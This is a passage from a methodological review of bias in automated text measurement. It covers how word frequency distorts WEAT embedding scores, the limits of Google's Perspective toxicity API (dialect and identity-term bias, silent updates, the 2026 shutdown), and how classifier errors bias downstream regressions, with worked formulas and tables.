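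The method also needs individual texts to rewrite, whereas a WEAT score describes a whole collection. The nearest equivalent would be to shuffle the words in each area's tweets, train an embedding on the shuffled text, and subtract its WEAT score, which could only come from word frequency, from the original score. This might overcorrect, because Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found that word frequency affected the embedding more strongly in shuffled text than in real text.

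### The case for embedding measures

Defenders of the measure can point to results that word frequency does not easily explain. Caliskan and colleagues found that the association of 50 occupations with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each job. Frequency could explain this if jobs held by women had rarer names, but there is no obvious reason why they should. Garg and colleagues found that an occupation's association with women followed people's stereotypes of the job more closely than women's actual share of it. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* cites a study of 20 social groups in which groups more strongly associated with warmth were also more strongly associated with competence, both in an embedding and in the IAT.

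These are good reasons to believe that embeddings record real associations. But this evidence comes from comparing many words within one collection of text, where each occupation or group is measured against the same reference words. It does not show that a score means the same thing in Atlanta and Salt Lake City, which differ in how often the names appear.

Van Loon and colleagues recommend correcting the measure by controlling for the frequency of the names, although this could also remove a real difference if people in areas with few Black residents were more prejudiced. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest duplicating documents until the words being compared are equally common. In the regional study, that would mean duplicating tweets until Black names were as common as white names in every area.

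A simpler alternative does without embeddings. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues tested a score based on counting which words occur close together:

$$\text{bias}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid A)}{P(w\mid B)}$$

A co-occurrence score compares how often a word $w$ appears near the words in group $A$ and near those in group $B$. If "nasty" appears near 2 in every 1,000 mentions of Black names and 1 in every 1,000 mentions of white names, the score is log 2, no matter how rare the Black names are. In shuffled text, the score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male words throughout. It is noisy for rare words, and it doesn't count synonyms, so a list with "nasty" but not "vile" would leave out some hostility.

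Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct the embedding itself. In many embeddings the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words seem similar. In GPT-2, an early language model, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997. Ono and colleagues subtract the average from every vector, then rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. When they did this for seven models and ten standard WEAT tests, more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. Some associations became stronger and others weaker.

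The rescaled vectors of the most crowded models also scored better on standard tests of word similarity, which counts in the method's favour. However, rescaling only reduces the influence of frequency to that of any other direction, and a better word-similarity score does not prove that the corrected WEAT measures prejudice across regions.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calculating margins of error around each word's position in GloVe. The margins are wider for rare words, which should stop researchers from reading too much into a name with few mentions. They would not have prevented the false finding about the 214 areas, because they measure random error, and the shift of rare names towards unpleasant words is systematic.

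## Toxicity scores from the Perspective API

The Perspective classifier, which rated *PBS NewsHour* as less civil than *The Rachel Maddow Show*, was trained on a very large number of human labels, unlike the embedding measures. Its errors can distort findings when researchers apply it to texts unlike those its annotators read, or use it to compare groups, languages or years for which its error rates differ.

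Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service. A researcher's script sends a text to Google's servers, which return a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and, if requested, scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. The service covers 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. It will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

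Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers tested it against labelled datasets in 83 of them, and used it to grade language model output in 61, measure online discussion in 50 and filter training text for language models in 29. The other 18 were critiques. New studies still rely on it. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), for example, used it to score posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election.

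### What the score measures

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), the training data include comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and the New York Times, and three to ten crowd workers labelled each comment. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports that Jigsaw then trains a large multilingual model, followed by a smaller network for each language that imitates it.

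Hartmann and colleagues dispute the assumption that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021), which found that toxic conversations tend to attract more replies. The same insult can repel one reader and attract another, so its effect does not depend on the text alone.

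The annotators did not apply the public definition either. Under that definition a comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A rude comment that made people stay and argue could therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the definition. The difference matters little in a study of rudeness, but it matters more for *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement*, which scored posts about climate change and chose Perspective because its definition matched "the disengaging effects of incivility". A post could get a high score for being rude, even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave.

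Perspective also scores each text without its context, so an insult gets the same score between close friends as between strangers. Hede and colleagues give an example from a civil interview on *NewsHour*, in which a teacher whose school had suffered a shooting called the idea of arming teachers the "stupidest" thing they had ever heard. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to a 2023 paper that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Jigsaw's documentation did not mention the limit. Tweets fit within the limit, but the passages that Hede and colleagues scored averaged about 200 words. If the limit already applied then, Perspective scored less than half of the average passage.

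The last problem is the scale. Jigsaw normalised the scores using a set of comments of which half were toxic, a far higher share than in most real collections. Suppose a score $s$ were the exact probability that a comment in the evenly split set is toxic. In a collection where the share of toxic comments is $\pi$, the probability would be

$$p=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

Some researchers count a comment as toxic if it scores at least 0.7. If scores were exact probabilities for a set of comments split evenly between toxic and non-toxic, a comment scoring 0.7 would have an 11% chance of being toxic (0.035 / 0.32) in a set where one comment in 20 is toxic. Perspective's scores are not exact probabilities even for the evenly split set, so this calculation mainly shows the direction of the error. Researchers who treat the average score as the share of toxic comments will usually overestimate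 that share.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing a threshold using their own labelled sample. Saveski, Roy and Roy had crowd workers label 3,000 tweets, chose the threshold on 600 of them and tested it on the rest.

Agreement with other software is weaker evidence. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open classifier, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it probably shares many of Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a classifier that reproduced all of Perspective's errors would have received a perfect score.

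Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's flaws are unusually visible because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own tools. In a test on a representative day of tweets, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models.

### The 23% rise in congressional incivility

In a prominent study, *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used Perspective to score 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress from 2009 to 2019, excluding retweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5, an increase of 23%. Some of the increase came from ruder politicians replacing more polite ones. When the researchers compared each politician's tweets with their own earlier ones, the yearly rise was about 70% as large.

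They also proposed retweets as a cause. The most uncivil tweets got about ten times as many retweets as the most civil ones, and politicians tended to become less civil after periods in which their uncivil tweets had done especially well. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told the Los Angeles Times (*The mean tweets are coming from inside the House*, 2022) that the people running the accounts were learning from these numbers.

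Frimer and colleagues validated Perspective against people's ratings of incivility and found a correlation of 0.63 overall, with 0.65 for Democratic raters and 0.58 for Republican raters. The overall correlation is higher than the 0.51 that Hede and colleagues found for news passages, and most researchers would regard it as adequate for comparing averages.

Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin got a much less favourable result in 2025 when they compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold that Gervais, Dye and Chin used. If precision and sensitivity were equal at the threshold with the highest F1, about two-thirds of the tweets that Perspective flagged were civil, and it missed about two-thirds of the uncivil ones.

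The two results are compatible. Suppose human judgements and Perspective's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.63, and coders count the rudest 5% of tweets as uncivil. If a researcher flags the 5% with the highest scores, about a third of those tweets will be among the coders' 5%, which gives an F1 of about 0.33. A tool can therefore rank tweets moderately well and still be poor at picking out the few that are uncivil. The definitions may also have differed, since a tweet can seem rude without meeting a coder's definition of political incivility.

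### Whether a weak classifier can track a trend

A tool that misses most uncivil tweets can still measure a trend if its error rates stay the same. The share of tweets it flags is

$$\text{flagged share}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate}$$

where $\pi$ is the true share of uncivil tweets. The invented figures below use error rates that give an F1 of about 0.33 in the first year.

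| | First year | Last year, if tweets grew ruder | Last year, if false alarms grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly uncivil | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Flagged as uncivil | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

In the second column, uncivil tweets rise by 60%, but the tool shows a rise of only 18%. The tool shows the same 18% rise in the third column, where there is no real trend. The F1 score in the first year does not help distinguish the two cases.

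False alarms could have increased if members of Congress changed the subjects they wrote about. Hede and colleagues tested for this kind of error using the 2,671 words that contributed most to the differences between the three news programmes. They put each word into five harmless sentences, such as "We wrote … on the page", and scored the sentences with Perspective. Sentences with ordinary words averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For 325 other inoffensive words, the average was at least two standard deviations higher, though no sentence reached 0.5. These words included "Trump", "president", "Republicans", "Democrats", "racism", "violence" and "you". A few dozen more, such as "killed", "shooting" and "Muslim", raised at least one of the five sentences to 0.5 or above.

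These words help explain why Perspective ranked *NewsHour* and *Maddow* in the wrong order. Words from the list of 325 appeared in 1,708 segments of *NewsHour* and 723 of *Maddow*. The words with stronger effects appeared in 196 segments of *NewsHour* and 55 of *Maddow*. *NewsHour* covered more subjects that Perspective associates with toxicity, and the sarcasm on *Maddow* contained few of the listed words.

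On the scale that Frimer and colleagues used, two standard deviations is 2 points, and the whole rise in Congress was 2.7 points. A single word affects the score of a full tweet less than that of a five- or six-word sentence, so it would take a large change in vocabulary to produce the entire rise. But Donald Trump's presidency changed what members of Congress wrote about. Frimer and colleagues found that tweets about Trump accounted for part of the increase, and interpreted this as politicians reacting uncivilly to him. Some of the increase may have come from his name itself. Their example of a highly uncivil tweet from 2019, which scored 47.6, accuses Virginia's governor of endorsing infanticide. "Infanticide" is also among the 325 words, so the score reflects both a harsh accusation and a word that would raise the score of a neutral news report.

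The same doubt applies to the explanation based on retweets. If tweets about Trump and shootings attracted more attention and also scored higher because of their vocabulary, uncivil tweets would appear to get more retweets even if rudeness had no effect.

There is also evidence that the rise on Twitter was real. Frimer and colleagues scored speeches in Congress from 1995 to 2020 and found no increase, and possibly a decline. The speeches would have covered many of the same subjects as the tweets, so if a change in vocabulary explained the rise, their scores should have risen too. This argument is weaker if Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each speech, where speakers are often thanking the chair. Three word-based tools, for hate speech, uncivil words and swear words, also generally showed a rise on Twitter. The swear-word result is the most reassuring of the three because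 swearing depends less on the subject than a word like "violence" does.

In *Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) studied nearly 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 17 countries over five years and found a marked increase in toxicity. Their findings give some support to the direction of the trend in the congressional study but not to its size, because they cover more countries and a shorter period.

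The 23% figure is harder to defend because Perspective scores are not counts, and a percentage change in their average has no clear meaning. If civil tweets averaged 11 points and uncivil ones 45, a rise in the overall average from 11.8 to 14.5 would mean the uncivil share had grown from about 2% to 10%. But if every tweet had gained 2.7 points because of its subject matter, the average would have risen by the same amount with no change in the uncivil share. The study is reasonable evidence that members of Congress became less civil on Twitter, but not that incivility grew by roughly a quarter.

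Researchers could test the trend directly by having people rate random tweets from each year without seeing the dates. Frimer and colleagues ran a similar test for political party and found that Perspective's accuracy did not depend on the party of the politician or the rater. Measuring a trend requires accuracy to hold across years. To distinguish the false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.5% in the table, people would have to read about 3,000 civil tweets from each of the two years. Comparing the average human rating in the first and last years takes fewer readings and answers the main question without Perspective. Ballard, DeTamble and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility in Congressional Tweets*, separately coded every tweet by a member of Congress from 2009 to 2020, so researchers could also compare their results with Perspective's year by year.

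Hede and colleagues advise social scientists not to use Perspective for political discourse at all. This is sound advice for comparing news programmes, but a researcher studying congressional tweets can justify using Perspective if they have human ratings from each period.

### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own research revealed Perspective's best-known bias. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores because they named an identity. In online comments, people often use such words in attacks, so the model had learned to treat the words as signs of an attack.

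Jigsaw changed the model and began publishing model cards, which report how well the model performs on texts that mention particular groups. According to its *Research* page, Jigsaw also ran a public competition to build models with less of this bias, using about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare for a commercial provider.

The repair was incomplete. Jigsaw had measured the bias with simple sentences of the form "I am …". When Hede and colleagues tested the updated model on other sentences, "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "feminism" and "women" each still raised the toxicity score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or above. They also cite a study in which "I am a blind person" scored significantly higher than "I am a tall person".

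Other tools trained on Jigsaw's data have the same weakness. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments from an earlier Jigsaw competition. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scored 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, a study of online hostility would count only the second as toxic. A researcher could then conclude that discussions of Muslims are more hostile than discussions of Christians, even if people wrote identical things about both.

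### African American English and reclaimed slurs

Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English correlated strongly with toxicity labels in several large datasets for training hate speech classifiers. Models trained on these data learned to associate the dialect with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flags African American English disproportionately. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) found significant racial and gender differences in how the tool performs in research on uncivil speech towards politicians.

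Ghimire's main test measured the gap in scores from toxic-bert, not Perspective. It compared 10,000 tweets that a language model had classified as African American English with high confidence and 10,000 that it had classified as standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard American English tweets. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, respectively.

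Those figures cannot show how much of the gap is bias, because nobody read the tweets to judge whether they were toxic. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless when calculating false positive rates. The African American English tweets had a median toxicity score of only about 0.05 but an average of 0.28, so a minority of tweets with very high scores accounts for much of the gap. Some of those tweets may contain swearing, which can be friendly or hostile. A better test is to compare sentences that have the same meaning but differ in dialect. Ghimire's teaching tool includes some of these pairs, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", and any difference between their scores has to come from the dialect.

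Reclaimed slurs are a related problem. Some gay and transgender people use words among themselves that would be insults from anyone else, and the studies Hartmann and colleagues review found that Perspective flags such posts disproportionately. More training data of the same kind would not solve this, because Perspective receives no information about who is speaking to whom. The same studies found that it often misses hatred that relies on hints or background knowledge, including hatred directed at marginalised groups. As a result, a study of who writes toxic posts will tend to overstate gay users' hostility, while a study of who receives abuse will tend to undercount the abuse aimed at them.

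Outside researchers can measure these gaps but cannot trace their cause, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or fully explain how it collected and labelled the texts. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a dialect, the reason could be the annotators' attitudes, their instructions or the particular comments they read, and each would need a different fix.

### Comparing languages

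Gianluca Nogara and colleagues found in 2025 that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable content in other languages. A study that used it to compare German and French politicians could therefore find a difference in toxicity that comes from the software. Measuring how toxicity changes over time within Germany would be safer, provided the error stayed constant.

Perspective can also score abusive text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Because Perspective uses a separate network for each language, a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two languages. Researchers comparing countries need human labels in every language, made with the same instructions, and a separate threshold for each language.

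### Silent changes to the model

Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining Perspective, because new slurs appear and extremists adopt coded terms that an old model would miss. But it did not number the versions or let researchers choose an older one. It announced changes in an online group and conceded that the announcements could not cover every update.

In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of updates to Perspective using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers give to language models to test whether the models continue them with toxic text. The collection came with Perspective scores. When the team rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from about 20,000 to 10,000. Rescoring also changed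 the order of 37 language models in a well-known ranking of how toxic their output is.

The drop may be smaller for ordinary text, because the collection's makers used the old scores to choose prompts, and texts chosen for high scores tend to score lower the second time. The new version may also have been more accurate. Even so, a team that scored comments every year as they appeared could have seen toxicity scores fall sharply after an update, with no change in what people wrote.

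The congressional study largely avoids this error. Frimer and colleagues sent the tweets to Perspective at one per second, so scoring them all took only about 15 days. An update during that time could have created a false trend only if they submitted the tweets in date order. Other studies that scored their texts in a single run have the same protection. Comparing their averages with those of a study from another year is still unsafe, and few researchers can state which version they used.

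An update can also leave old problems in place. After a major update in 2022, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins tested Perspective on a new set of difficult sentences and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxicity (*Critical Perspectives*).

### What researchers can replicate after the shutdown

Once Perspective closes, other researchers can rerun a study's statistics if its authors saved the scores. But they cannot rescore the texts to check those numbers, add later years to a series, or test whether changing a name in a sentence changes its score. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have asked the company to release its models and annotation guidelines, and they propose requirements for a successor.

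They have also released an archive of scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they submitted 6.2 million records from 77 public datasets and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive contains all six scores for each text, the date and time of the request, and an identifier that links to the original dataset. It omits the texts, so a score is of little use if the original post has disappeared.

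Many of the datasets include human labels, so researchers can still calculate the final version's sensitivity and false positive rate for different groups and languages. They can also run a new tool on the same texts and see how its scores relate to Perspective's. They cannot use the archive to recover the versions that earlier papers used, because every score dates from the summer of 2026. The archive also contains little of the material that social scientists study. Nearly a third of the records come from Civil Comments, and only three datasets, with about 15,000 records in total, are linked to papers that measured online discourse.

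The congressional tweets are not in the archive, but Frimer and colleagues put their data in a public repository. If the repository includes each tweet's score, people could still read samples from 2009 and 2019 and calculate Perspective's error rates in both years.

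## How scoring errors change a regression on news comments

After scoring a set of texts, researchers often run a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with one or more others. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested how Perspective's errors affect the results. They used 448,000 comments posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, taken from Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw released. People had labelled every comment for toxicity and for whether it disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, so the researchers could run each regression twice, once with the human labels and once with Perspective's.

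Perspective did very well by the usual standards, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But it was more likely to wrongly label comments toxic if they disclosed an identity. The correlation between its errors and disclosure was 0.121, which looks small.

### One relationship hidden and one invented

The first regression used a comment's number of likes, its toxicity and the interaction of the two to predict whether the comment disclosed an identity. The interaction lets the effect of likes differ between toxic and civil comments. Perspective's labels obscured a direct relationship between likes and disclosure, so a researcher using them could have concluded that toxicity explained the whole connection.

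The second regression predicted toxicity from likes, disclosure and their interaction. Likes had no detectable relationship with toxicity when the regression used human labels, but comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when it used Perspective's labels. A researcher relying on Perspective could therefore have published the finding that readers reward civility.

The false effect was small enough that a careful author might have dismissed it. The comparison also treats the majority view of each comment's annotators as correct, an assumption TeBlunthuis and colleagues acknowledge. If the annotators were too quick to call comments about race toxic, the regressions with human labels would be wrong too.

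### Errors in a share

The simplest downstream estimate is a share. As with the congressional tweets, the share a tool reports depends on the true share $p$, the sensitivity $s$ and the false positive rate $f$:

$$\text{observed share} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

| | Truly toxic | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Toxic according to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 80% | 3% | 10.7% |
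| Group B | 10% | 80% | 8% | 15.2% |
| Group C | 10% | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Group D | 20% | 70% | 5% | 18.0% |

Groups A and B are equally toxic, but the tool shows a gap of 4.5 percentage points because its false positive rate differs between them. Groups C and D differ by 10 points, but the tool shows only 6.5. When two groups have the same error rates, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by $s-f$, here 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. This factor is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect tool that does better than guessing. Equal error rates therefore shrink a gap between groups but cannot create or reverse one.

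Scoring errors can make each group's share of toxic comments wrong even when the error rates are the same for every group. *RoB-SPEO*, a guide to judging studies of workplace health risks, makes the same point about estimates of how common something is. The tool's figure is too high for Group C and too low for Group D. With these error rates, it would be right only if one in seven of a group's comments were toxic, because the misses and false alarms would then cancel out.

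### When the tool scores the outcome

Suppose a researcher regresses toxicity $y$ on a single predictor $x$, but has only the tool's score, $y+e$, where $e$ is the error. The slope of a simple linear regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor, so the researcher gets

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,y+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

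where $\beta$ is the slope with correct labels. If $x$ marks which of two groups a comment belongs to, the last term is the difference between the groups' average errors. The average error is 0.7 points in Group A and 5.2 in Group B, which gives the false gap of 4.5. In Groups C and D the average errors are +1.5 and −2.0, a difference of −3.5 points, which reduces the gap from 10 to 6.5.

If the errors average zero at every value of $x$, the slope is unbiased and only its margin of error grows. Errors in a numerical rating can roughly meet this condition. Knox and colleagues explain that errors in yes-or-no labels rarely do, because the two kinds of mistake would have to balance exactly. A tool can err only by labeling a toxic comment civil or a civil comment toxic, so its average error in a group depends on the share of comments that are toxic. This is why the average errors in Groups C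 and D have opposite signs even though the error rates are identical.

By the same formula, the shift in the slope is the correlation, here 0.121, times the standard deviation of the errors, divided by the standard deviation of $x$. An error on a yes-or-no label is −1 or 1, and 8% of Perspective's labels were wrong, so the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If one comment in ten disclosed an identity, the standard deviation of $x$ would be 0.3, and the shift would be 0.121 × 0.28 / 0.3, or about 11 percentage points. Even if half the comments did, the shift would be nearly 7 points. A simple comparison based on Perspective would overstate the toxicity of comments that disclose an identity, relative to other comments, by the size of the shift.

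The false effect of likes is harder to explain. Perspective's errors had almost no correlation with likes (0.007), and that correlation had the opposite sign from the false effect. However, the regression included an interaction between likes and identity disclosure, so its coefficient for likes describes only comments that do not disclose an identity, and the errors may follow a different pattern in those comments. A near-zero correlation across all comments therefore does not rule out bias in a more detailed regression.

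### When the tool scores the predictor

A study might instead ask whether toxicity affects something else, such as how many replies a comment gets. Now the tool scores the predictor, and the researcher has $x+u$ instead of $x$. If the error $u$ is random and unrelated to both toxicity and replies, the slope becomes

$$\beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

The estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If a quarter of the variation is noise, a true slope of 2 becomes 1.5. This shrinkage is called attenuation. A true slope of zero stays at zero. The statistical test therefore remains valid but is less likely to detect a real effect, as *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes for studies of diet.

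For yes-or-no labels, the slope is multiplied by a different factor, the share of truly uncivil comments among those labelled uncivil minus the share among those labelled civil. In the first section's example of a thousand newspaper comments, 60 of the 114 that the tool labelled uncivil really were uncivil, and so were 40 of the 886 that it labelled civil. If uncivil comments get ten more replies on average than civil ones, a regression on the tool's labels would give a difference of 10 × (0.526 − 0.045), or 4.8 replies, which is less than half the true difference even though the tool is 90.6% accurate.

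The bias reverses direction when the predictor is the share of toxic comments in a whole city or county. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that the same uniform errors that weaken a relationship between individuals exaggerate one between groups. Suppose Groups C and D are two cities whose true toxicity differs by 10 points, and trust in neighbours is 5 points lower in the more toxic one. Trust then falls by 0.5 points for each point of toxicity. The tool measures a toxicity gap of only 6.5 points, so the estimated fall is 0.77 points.

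### Whether measurement error makes findings cautious

TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe a widespread misconception that measurement error only weakens findings, so that a result which is significant despite a noisy tool must be real. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, reviewed 565 publications and found this belief still common in leading medical journals, almost always without supporting analysis.

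The belief is correct for a linear regression with one predictor and random errors. Knox and colleagues show that a weaker version holds more generally. When a tool scores the predictor, a researcher can still test whether an effect exists and in which direction it runs. This requires that the scores tend to rise with the construct, that the errors do not depend on the outcome, and that the researcher fully accounts for every confounder (any variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome). Knox and colleagues also warn that ordinary margins of error are too narrow, because they ignore the uncertainty from training the tool on a sample.

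Even under these conditions, published effects from small, noisy studies will tend to be too large if researchers publish only their significant results, because only an unusually large estimate reaches statistical significance in such studies.

Adding a second predictor is enough to break the rule. Suppose toxic comments get ten more replies than civil ones, and topic has no effect of its own. Political comments are 20% toxic and sports comments 10%, so political comments get one more reply on average. To test whether topic matters, the researcher compares political and sports comments that have the same toxicity label. The tool that assigns the labels has 70% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate for both topics.

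| Comments compared | Truly toxic, politics | Truly toxic, sports | Extra replies for politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 20% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Labelled toxic by the tool | 78% | 61% | 1.7 |
| Labelled civil by the tool | 7.3% | 3.4% | 0.4 |

If the labels were correct, political and sports comments with the same label would get the same number of replies on average. A gap remains with the tool's labels because political comments are more often toxic than sports comments with the same label. If there were equal numbers of comments on each topic, errors that are uniform across topics would lead a linear regression that controls for the label to show, falsely, that being political adds about 0.6 replies to a comment.

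Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat left it at 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the false relationship was significant in 92% of the runs.

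Random error in a control variable can also hide a real effect. Brakenhoff and colleagues added random error to the records of 7,395 patients to see how it changed the estimated link between blood pressure and heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. The estimate became stronger or weaker depending on which control variable had the error.

Nonlinear models cause a separate problem. Logistic regression compares odds, the share of toxic comments divided by the share of civil ones. Suppose that on two websites, the odds of a toxic comment are 2.25 times as high for anonymous commenters as for named ones. On the first site, 20% of anonymous and 10% of named comments are toxic, and on the second, 2.2% and 1%. If the tool has the same sensitivity of 70% and false positive rate of 5% for both groups on both sites, the measured odds ratios are 1.69 and 1.15. A researcher would conclude that anonymity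 matters more on the first site, although the true odds ratio is the same on both.

Systematic error can bias a result in any direction, even in the simplest regression. In one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, the tool's errors depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true effect.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analyzed 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They found that toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in a thread according to human labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model. Haiku often mistakes the word "you" for a sign of toxicity, and people write "you" more in replies to replies. Yue and Vance prove that the slope from any tool's yes-or-no labels is the true slope times $s-f$, where $s$ is the rate of correct detections and $f$ is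 the rate of false alarms, plus two terms for how these rates vary with the predictor. Only these two terms can create a trend or, for a tool better than guessing, reverse one. For Haiku, false alarms made up 90% of the distortion.

### Why more data makes a false result more certain

A larger sample narrows the margin of error but leaves the systematic error unchanged. Groups A and B are equally toxic, so the true gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval narrows around 4.5 points as the sample grows.

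| Comments per group | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | −4.8 to 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.2 to 4.8 |

Only the smallest study's interval contains the true value. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated regression in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

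To measure the effect of sample size, Yue and Vance tested whether toxicity in the news comments rose, fell or did neither as threads went deeper. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in every sample of 100,000. In 7% of the smaller samples and 48% of the larger ones, Haiku's labels showed a significant rise while the human labels showed a significant fall.

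Random error in a control variable has the same effect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a study would find a false relationship when the measurements had a reliability of 0.4. The rate was 12% with 30 observations, 48% with 3,000 and 76% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker confounding in the larger studies. The usual target is 5%. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists generally accept, the rate was still 25% in the largest study.

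### Why a more accurate tool may not reduce the bias

Suppose a new version of the tool lowers the false positive rate from 3% to 1% in Group A and from 8% to 6% in Group B. The new version is more accurate for both groups, but the false gap is still 4.5 points. If only Group A's rate falls, overall accuracy still rises, but the false gap grows to 6.3 points.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. They labelled the records with three imaginary tools.

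| Tool's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate tools gave worse estimates, in opposite directions. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to produce this result, so the simulation shows only that it is possible. They also used eight language models to rescore pupils' essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. Human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The closest estimate came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the graders' scores, although the model that agreed best with the graders had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the shrinkage may be due to ordinary noise,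 which widens the spread of the scores, since researchers usually express such effects relative to that spread.

Improving a very noisy control variable can at first make false findings more common. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings usually peak at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, the measurements are so poor that a study rarely detects any relationship, true or false.

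More accurate labelling also cannot fix a poor definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulated a case in which the written definition for labelling protests was incomplete. The regression remained biased even as the language model's labelling error approached zero.

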